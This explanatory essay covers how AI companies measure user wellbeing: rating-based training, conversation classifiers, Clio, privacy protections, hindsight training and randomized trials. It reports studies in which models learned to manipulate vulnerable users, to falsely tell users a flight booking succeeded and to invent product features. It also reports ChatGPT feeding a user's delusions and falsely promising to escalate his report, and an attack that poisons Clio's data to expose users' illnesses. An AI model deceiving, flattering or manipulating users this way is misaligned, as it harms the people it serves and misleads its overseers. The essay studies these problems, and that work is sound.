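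The comparison also covers only people who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. To test one possible consequence more directly, Anthropic's researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which is a broader target than user ratings. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training on a broader target thus seems to avoid the worst effect of raw ratings, but it doesn't make disempowering answers less common.

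### Users who are easier to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how training on ratings can put a small group at risk. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model that simulated the user.

In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some rewarded encouragement and others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using hints in their backgrounds, such as a description of someone as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else proper advice. The trained model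 often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which makes sense if the test questions don't sound like they come from those users. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

The simulation shows that training on ratings can produce this behaviour if some users reward it, but the researchers wrote those users' preferences themselves. The known effects of training on ratings in real products are milder. Meta's use of heart reactions produced a bubbly tone and sentimental goodbyes, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to indiscriminate flattery. Neither case shows that a model learned to single out vulnerable people.

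Even when a chatbot flatters everyone, the flattery can harm some people far more than others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Newspaper cases can't establish how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot. Mental health professionals told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most at risk. That share is larger than the 2% in the simulation.

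### Sycophancy in later models

Developers have made some progress since the April 2025 update. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. In January 2026 Anthropic said that sycophancy had been declining with each generation of its models but had not disappeared, though it gave no figures. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy has tended to increase with model size, so the decline probably resulted from deliberate work.

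Over roughly the same period, the share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose. People may have begun to confide in Claude more, or better models may have given them fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the rated ones. Anthropic's researchers couldn't separate these explanations. They also noted that users often ask for verdicts and scripts, so a model could stop flattering people entirely and still take over decisions they would rather have made themselves.

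Companies also still have a commercial reason to make chatbots flatter users. Some ChatGPT users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Where ratings are informative

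Ratings still have some value. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, the predicted and actual numbers of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, although contented people might do both. *CharacterFlywheel* found that predicted thumbs mostly agreed with a reward model trained on judgments of which chatbot version was better.

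These results are good evidence that ratings reflect what users like. Whether ratings also reflect what is useful depends on what users can check before rating. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it, and someone who asks for a shorter email can see that it is shorter. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations in the December sample, and well under 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. For a large share of assistant use, a company therefore has little reason to fear that a satisfied user has been misled, and it can often run the code itself as a further check.

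User ratings can be unreliable even for technical work. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. In one of their simulations, an assistant tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure earned bad ratings, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. A thumbs-up at that moment shows only that the user liked the message. Asking again after the confirmation email should have arrived would produce an informative rating, because the user could then tell whether the flight had been booked.

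## Classifying chatbot conversations for signs of wellbeing

Few users rate a chatbot's answers, and those who do may not yet know how things will turn out. But people also write about their lives in their chats. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A company could learn a lot from such conversations, but most users would not want its staff to read them. A language model can instead read each conversation and answer fixed questions about it, and the company can keep only the answers. Anthropic used a model this way to look for disempowerment.

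### OpenAI's 25 classifiers

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 questions that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote the questions.

Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are more specific, and each runs only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but the specific classifiers can't recover anything the broad ones miss.

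| What the specific classifiers read | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | 12 | Seeks emotional support; prefers the chatbot to people; fears addiction |
| Assistant's messages | 6 | Uses a pet name; makes demands on the user; claims to be sentient |
| An exchange between the two | 2 | Accepts or asks for a title such as "girlfriend"; asks for very private information |

If a recently divorced man tells ChatGPT at midnight that he finds it easier to talk to than his friends, the broad classifiers for loneliness and dependence would probably flag the conversation. More specific classifiers would then check whether he prefers the chatbot to people and whether the chatbot called him "honey". If he had instead asked for help with a short story about a lonely man, no classifier should flag the conversation, because their instructions exclude fiction.

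Long conversations cause more false alarms. In one version of the method, a conversation counts as positive if any message in it does. If the model wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction that scores each conversation by the chance that a random sample of its messages would include a flagged one. With samples of ten, a hundred-message conversation containing one flagged message scores 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat but didn't change the overall pattern. For their main analysis of ChatGPT, the researchers had the model classify each conversation as a whole.

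### A few users account for much of the emotional use

That analysis covered more than 3 million conversations and focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT in Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, some more than twice as often.

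Even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in over half of their conversations.

The overall percentage of emotional conversations doesn't show how they are distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each and 3% of all the conversations are emotional. Those 300 conversations could come from 300 people who had one each, or from 30 people whose conversations were all emotional. The second case would be a better reason to worry about dependence, but a company can recognise it only by linking each person's conversations. Phang and colleagues did this with internal user identifiers, and stored the labels but not the text of the conversations.

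They also tracked power users over time. Most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. Some of the falls may reflect how people entered the study, since someone who joins on an unusually heavy day will often return to more normal behaviour.

About 400 of the power users had also answered a survey. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the broad classifiers more often, and they more often expressed affection and sought support. The labels are therefore related to how groups of users see the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show that they can identify a particular lonely person. The survey also had no questions about how people's lives were going. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who never used the site.

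### How Clio groups conversations

EmoClassifiersV1 can find only what its designers thought to ask about. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, present a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had specified in advance. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract features.** A model describes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
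2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups descriptions whose numbers are similar.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Summarize.** A model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
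5. **Audit.** A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The divorced man's conversation might be summarized as "the user sought comfort after the end of a marriage" and grouped with thousands of others about separation. An analyst would see the group's size and summary, but not his messages.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. But it can't find a harm that affects only a handful of people, because it discards small groups by design. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it cannot prove a pattern is absent.

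### Measuring mood within a conversation

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied Clio to about 4.5 million conversations. The researchers removed requests to produce content, such as blog posts and stories, then kept conversations in which people sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. These made up 2.9% of the total, with companionship and role-play together accounting for less than 0.5%.

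These shares depend heavily on how the category is defined. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that about 6% asked for personal advice. That category included questions about health and personal finance, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use doubled.

To measure mood, a model rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale, from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. The measure covers only conversations with at least six user messages. If a user's opening messages are negative (−0.5) and the closing ones are neutral (0), the change is +0.5. On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, and large changes in either direction were rare.

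Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but noted that it had measured people's language and not their emotional states. The small improvement may also arise because people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in calmer terms. Randomly assigning people to two versions of Claude would help control for this pattern, because it should appear in both groups' conversations.

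A deeper problem is that Anthropic told the model to judge only the expressed tone and ignore the subject. The instructions, published in *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), include "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. Under these instructions, a suicidal person who became calmer but no safer would count as having improved.

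Anthropic also compared Claude's labels with those of three people on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude agreed with them 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation and 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. But pushback occurred in under 10% of the supportive conversations in the main study, and if it was equally rare in the test sample, a model that never reported pushback would have agreed with people more than 90% of the time.

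### Published rates of distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave OpenAI's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (suicidal thoughts or intent, including implicit signs) |
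| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, while mania can involve grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Some people show more than one sign, so the three groups overlap.

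OpenAI described these estimates as initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It does not appear to have updated them since October 2025. It also gave no error rates for its detection system, and small errors make a large difference to estimates of signs this rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the people who show a sign and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users show the sign, then among 100,000 users:

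- 150 show it, and the classifier flags 135 of them.
- 99,850 don't, and the classifier flags about 999 of them.
- Only 135 of the 1,134 flags, or about 12%, are correct.

For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the other users.

A company can still estimate the overall rate from such flags if it knows how often the classifier errs:

True rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of true cases caught − false-positive rate)

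Here the classifier flags 1.13% of users, so the true rate is (1.13% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 0.15%. But if the false-positive rate were 1.1%, the true rate would be 0.04%, and if it were 0.9%, the true rate would be 0.26%. To measure the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 ordinary cases, which is the kind of reading that automated classification was supposed to avoid. A company could use conversations that people volunteer as feedback, as Anthropic did, but those people may not be typical.

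A second classifier could also check the flagged cases. If it were equally accurate and made independent errors, it would leave about 122 correct flags and 10 wrong ones per 100,000 users. But two language models may misread the same conversations, such as a novelist's research into suicide. If the second model repeated half of the first one's wrong flags, only about 20% of the remaining flags would be correct.

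False flags, like exaggerated survey answers, matter less in a randomized comparison, but only if both versions of the assistant produce them at the same rate. A version that asks more personal questions will get more personal answers, so the classifiers may flag more of its users even if those users are no worse off.

### What a transcript can and cannot show

Some problems are visible in the text of a conversation. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to him.

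A chatbot's effect on someone's life is harder to see in conversations. If a divorced man's messages become lonelier, the chatbot may be drawing him away from his friends, or he may have just lost a custody hearing. Phang and colleagues could not tell such explanations apart using conversations alone, which is partly why they also ran a randomized trial. If he stops writing, he may have found company or become too depressed to type. Either way, he leaves no text to classify, so the measured rate of loneliness among users would fall.

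Friendly language is also ambiguous. One classifier lists "Thank you for being here" as an example of affection towards the chatbot. The man might write this because he depends on it, or to be polite after it has helped him plan a difficult conversation with his daughter. A cheerful conversation could still end with a bad decision about the custody case.

Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed OpenAI's work rated more than 1,800 of its model's responses as desirable or undesirable, and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If those are plain percentages, some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved of 80% of responses at random would agree on 68% of them. The figure also measures agreement only about the model's responses, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would agree that a user was suicidal, or whether an interview would confirm it.

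### What privacy protections guarantee

Companies use several kinds of protection when they analyse conversations, and these offer quite different guarantees.

| Protection | What it ensures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | The text no longer contains the names and numbers that the system recognised | A job, a village and a rare illness may identify someone together |
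| Minimum group size | Every published group has at least a set number of members | All the members may share the same secret, or some may be fake |
| Differential privacy | One person's data can change the chance of any published result only slightly | Many releases add up, and the company still holds the original data |

Differential privacy is the only one of these with a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person, whatever else an attacker knows. If D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in one person's conversations, then for any set of possible results S:

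P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With an ε of 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the divorced man's conversations as without them.

For a simple count, a company can provide this protection by adding or subtracting a random number, typically about 10 when ε is 0.1. If 1,500 users out of a million show signs of loneliness, publishing 1,490 or 1,512 makes little difference. In a group of 12 people, the noise would hide almost everything. The protection weakens with each new report. In the worst case, a year of weekly reports at an ε of 0.1 adds up to an ε of 5.2, which would allow a result to be about 180 times as likely with one person's data as without it.

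Rates from EmoClassifiersV1 would suit this method because each user can contribute a single yes or no. Clio's summaries are harder to protect because they are text, and a random number can't be added to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues say this is why Clio has no formal privacy guarantee and relies on several imperfect layers of protection.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) show in *CLIOPATRA* how those layers can fail together. They ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and simulated an attacker who could add conversations to the data. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, and was nearly always right when the attack produced a confident answer. A minimum group size gives little protection against an attacker who can supply the other members of the group. Text in the conversations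 can also mislead the model that removes private details, and the automated audit missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer people when the system analysed more conversations.

The researchers did not attack Anthropic's live system, and they reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Outside auditors had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider people who plant conversations, and that wider access gives such people more reason to do so. Their experiment is good evidence that Clio's protections can fail, but not that they have failed for any real user.

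Annamalai and colleagues name Urania as a similar system that does have formal privacy guarantees. In general, a system can provide such guarantees for text by counting words or topics, adding noise to the counts, and having a model write a summary from only the noisy counts. The model never receives the original conversations, so it can't leak them. However, the summary loses detail, and rare topics disappear first. This is a particular problem for research on wellbeing because the people most at risk are few.

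### Consent and action on individuals

Phang and colleagues obtained explicit consent from people in their trial, and argue that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. For the wider analysis of ChatGPT, they relied on OpenAI's data policy. The case for asking each user was weaker there because the analysis did not change the product, but people who confide in a chatbot may not expect a classifier to label them lonely.

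Asking everyone to opt in would bring back non-response bias, and the company couldn't check for it without analysing the conversations of people who had said no. A clear notice with an easy way to opt out would still give people a choice and would probably lose fewer of them.

The case for consent becomes stronger when a company acts on a label. Anthropic's safety teams use Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, and planned to let users add trusted contacts. OpenAI also uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise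 risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the company does next. Sending a novelist's question to a more careful model delays the answer by a few seconds. Telling a teenager's parents that he may be suicidal could frighten the family or reveal a secret, and if only 12% of flags are correct, there would be about seven false alarms for every real case flagged. Missing a real case could be far worse. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that the safeguards had failed in this way. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that a classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, and that the company is adjusting its thresholds. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

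Human reviewers could sort the flags, but this would reduce users' privacy. With 800 million weekly users, the classifier in the example would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each reviewer could check 500 a week, the company would need about 18,000 reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

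Users may not know which of these things will happen. When Brooks realised he had been deluded, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him it would escalate the matter internally and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler describes these as false promises.

### Training an assistant on the labels

OpenAI teaches its models how to respond to distress and grades their responses using the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies. The models improved much more on the automated tests than in the clinicians' ratings.

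| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired responses, automated tests | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% (from 73% to 8% of responses) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the automated tests compared the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The sets of conversations may also have differed. But we would expect this gap if the model had partly learned to satisfy the guides in ways that clinicians value less. The clinicians still found a substantial improvement, so the training did more than raise an automated score.

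These tests grade what the assistant writes, and training it on labels of what users write would be riskier. Phang and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which an assistant uses emotional cues to shape a user's behaviour or preferences for its own goals. If developers rewarded Claude for a rise in sentiment, it could learn to ask about something pleasant just before the conversation ended. The man's score might rise from −0.5 to +0.5 even if he hadn't slept, called a friend or dealt with the custody case. The assistant could also gain by annoying unhappy people into leaving before their sixth message, since the measure excludes shorter conversations.

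A penalty for signs of dependence could fail in a similar way. Whenever the man said he preferred the chatbot to his friends, it might reply with a short lecture about human connection. He would soon learn not to say so, and the classifier would record less dependence even if he talked to the chatbot for just as long every night.

Labels of the assistant's own behaviour are safer training targets than labels of users' behaviour. If developers don't want the assistant to use pet names or claim to be sentient, a fall in those labels is most of what they wanted, although the assistant might replace "honey" with another endearment. To check labels of users' behaviour, a company could keep one set of classifiers out of training and compare the results with hours of use and surveys of the heaviest users. If flagged dependence halved but those users still talked to the chatbot for four hours a night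 and called it their only friend in surveys, the training would probably have changed only what they told the chatbot.

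## Measuring whether an assistant left its user better off

Classifiers can label what a person writes to a chatbot, but the chatbot's help usually takes effect after the conversation ends. Suppose a tenant whose boiler has been broken for two weeks asks an assistant to write a furious email to her landlord. She likes the email and sends it. Whether it helps her depends on how the landlord responds, and perhaps on the reference he writes when she moves out.

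### What developers say they aim for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits were one of the measures that the over-agreeable GPT-4o update had done well on a few months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that failure and promised better measures of long-term usefulness, but did not describe them.

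OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has been based on five values since October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) defines one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new text, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against optimizing for immediate approval and gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email.

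Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the idea of endorsed use. It accepts reliance on Claude that the user "would endorse on reflection." It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that people should leave a conversation feeling better off. The tenant would feel better off after telling her landlord what she thinks of him, so a company would need some way to check whether she actually is.

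### Task success, return visits and the user's own goals

Task success is easy to measure when a computer can check the work, as it can with code. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler asks an assistant to write a furious email to her landlord. The assistant succeeds at the task once it writes the email well, and its score is the same whether the landlord fixes the boiler or stops answering her. Askell and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate desires from their final goals. The tenant's immediate desire is the email, and her final goal is a working boiler. A company that measures only whether she got the email will reward the assistant for doing what she asked, even when it doesn't help her.

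Return visits can mislead in either direction. Suppose an assistant helps a tenant write to her landlord about a broken boiler. If he mends it, she has no reason to come back. If he replies with a threat, she may return that evening for help with her answer, and again the next day. Return visits do carry some information, since people would probably stop asking an assistant for spreadsheet formulas if the formulas didn't work. But the company can't tell from the visits alone whether the assistant helped a particular user.

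A company could ask users for their goals at the start and check later whether they reached them. Anthropic has asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI. According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, many said they wanted more time for life outside work, and a worker in Colombia said AI had made it possible to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The company's logs would show only a short conversation, which could also have come from someone who gave up.

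Goals also change, sometimes for good reasons. While drafting the email, the tenant might realise she would rather move out. If the company scored the assistant on whether she got her boiler mended, it would count a useful conversation as a failure. The company can avoid this by asking her about the help itself once she knows the outcome.

### Judging an answer after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when developers train an assistant on such later judgements. In ordinary training, a rater judges an answer immediately and therefore has to guess how well it will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess by making the prospects sound better than they are. In the researchers' alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the rater sees a simulated outcome first. One of their settings was an online shop:

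1. A simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask.
2. The customer talks to the chatbot and buys one of the three, or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the television has 8K.
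4. A simulated rater compares two such episodes and picks the better one. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices.

The researchers scored each customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,200 scored 0.8.

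Training one small chatbot on immediate ratings raised its average rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' real benefit fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Training it on ratings given with hindsight raised the average rating to only 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with another model, trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement.

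| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed users only at the end of the conversation would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is the clearest experimental evidence for surveying them later, although it comes from a shop where everyone discovers the truth at once.

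Other consequences take longer, and Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a rater can miss by judging after N steps:

Largest possible error = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is how much a consequence counts compared with one a step earlier. If each step is a day and consequences count 10% less with each day that passes (γ = 0.9), a rater who waits a week could still miss up to 43% of the largest possible difference between two answers, and one who waits 30 days could miss about 4%. If consequences count only 1% less each day (γ = 0.99), the figures are 92% and 73%. A week may be long enough to judge help with an email about a boiler, but it is far too short to judge advice about a change of career.

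### Where a simulated outcome can mislead

Simulation lets developers evaluate advice without waiting for real outcomes or exposing people to the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model matter less than errors in a rater's expectations because the chatbot can't inflate the world model's forecast through persuasion. In their test, using a weaker world model reduced the benefit from 0.18 to 0.12, but it remained positive.

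But a chatbot can still exploit errors in a forecast that it can't change. Suppose the world model wrongly assumes that landlords always give in to angry emails. The simulated tenants who send them will get their boilers mended and report that they are glad, so training will favour angrier emails. The danger is smaller in the simulated shop, where the simulation can look up whether a television has 8K, but nobody has a similar record of how landlords respond.

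Non-buyers in the human study learned nothing new before their second rating, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a good television wouldn't know to regret it. A developer who trained an assistant only to minimize regret could get one that advises against everything, just as a platform could minimize regretted use by driving its users away. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture real situations with many stages, where one decision changes the next.

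### What randomized trials have found

A company can randomly assign people to different assistants and follow them for weeks, instead of relying on guesswork or simulation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, run at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British participants. Some of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of these later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was 60% even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, and the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice did not improve participants' wellbeing.

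Twenty minutes of advice was unlikely to noticeably change how people's lives were going. If the trial had split its participants evenly between two groups, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is more than twice the effect that changing a feed's ranking typically has over months. The advice may well have helped with a sore knee or a job application without affecting general wellbeing, and asking about that specific problem would have been more likely to reveal the benefit.

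Reports of following advice can also overstate its influence, since someone who "followed" a suggestion to see a doctor may have been going anyway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured influence with real donations. Participants decided how to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment shows that people can find advice convincing without acting on it, though it tested only one kind of decision and can't establish how much an assistant's advice changes people's lives.

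The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. However, the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The kind of conversation, which they did assign, had mixed effects. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones, so a company would have to decide which outcome mattered more to say which group was better off. Impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial couldn't show how people would have fared without it.

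### Wanting an assistant without liking it more

Satisfaction and return visits can also move in opposite directions as people get used to an assistant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity, at a strength they could adjust, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

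In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of attachment, averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. Feelings of being understood declined with all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. People with those versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

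A developer choosing between these versions would get a different answer from each measure. Enjoyment ratings strongly favour the warmer assistant on the first day but only slightly after a month. Users want to come back to it more throughout the month, but helpfulness ratings show no preference at any point. At least in this case, a company that asked "Was this helpful?" instead of "Did you enjoy this?" would have avoided the mistake on the first day.

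The rise in sadness calls for some caution because it came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The sessions also followed a schedule, so the number of conversations doesn't show how often people would have returned by choice. But the result fits the worry about return visits, because the warmer versions made people want more contact without leaving them better off.

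Trials need a comparison group even when the assistant is designed to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a multi-institution trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, examines whether such an app raises wellbeing or protects people from a decline. If mood falls by 5 points over a winter in the comparison group but by only 2 among app users, the app helped, although a survey of its users alone would show them getting worse.

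### A delayed survey in practice

Trials with paid participants are too slow and expensive to run for every new model. A company could run something cheaper on its ordinary users all the time:

1. **Sample.** Choose users at random, then one of each person's conversations. Choosing conversations directly would give somebody who has 50 a week 50 times the influence of somebody who has one.
2. **Ask a week later.** Remind the user of the conversation, inside the app and after login so that nobody else sees it, and ask: "Knowing how it turned out, would you want the same help again?" The options are "yes", "no", "too early to tell" and "I didn't use it". Anyone who picks "too early" gets the question again after three months.
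3. **Correct for non-response.** Weight the answers, and pay a small random sample enough that nearly all of them reply, as a check on the weights.
4. **Keep a holdout.** Leave a random group of users on the previous version for six months, apart from urgent safety fixes, and send them the same question.
5. **Keep the answers out of training.** Nobody uses them to select training data, adjust a reward model or compare drafts of the next assistant. The company compares the two groups only on dates it fixed in advance.

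Suppose 80% of users say yes. To reliably detect a change of one percentage point, the company needs about 25,000 answers from each group. Weighting makes estimates less precise, so assume it needs 50% more, or about 38,000. If 5% of people reply, it has to ask roughly 750,000 people in each group, or 1.5 million in all. A service with hundreds of millions of users could do this without asking anyone more than once a year.

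If everyone spent ten seconds answering or dismissing the question, it would take up about 4,200 hours of users' time. Paying 4,000 people $10 each to reply would cost $40,000 and, if nearly all of them replied, would estimate the true rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. The holdout is probably the largest burden, because the company has to keep an old model running for half a year and the people using it have to do without the improvements.

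The company could learn that a new version raised thumbs-up ratings from 90% to 93% while the share of users who would want the same help again fell from 80% to 78%. The immediate ratings alone would have favoured the new version. The holdout also accounts for luck, which should be equally common in both groups. For example, the tenant may credit the email when her landlord mended the boiler because a relative complained.

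### What the survey would miss

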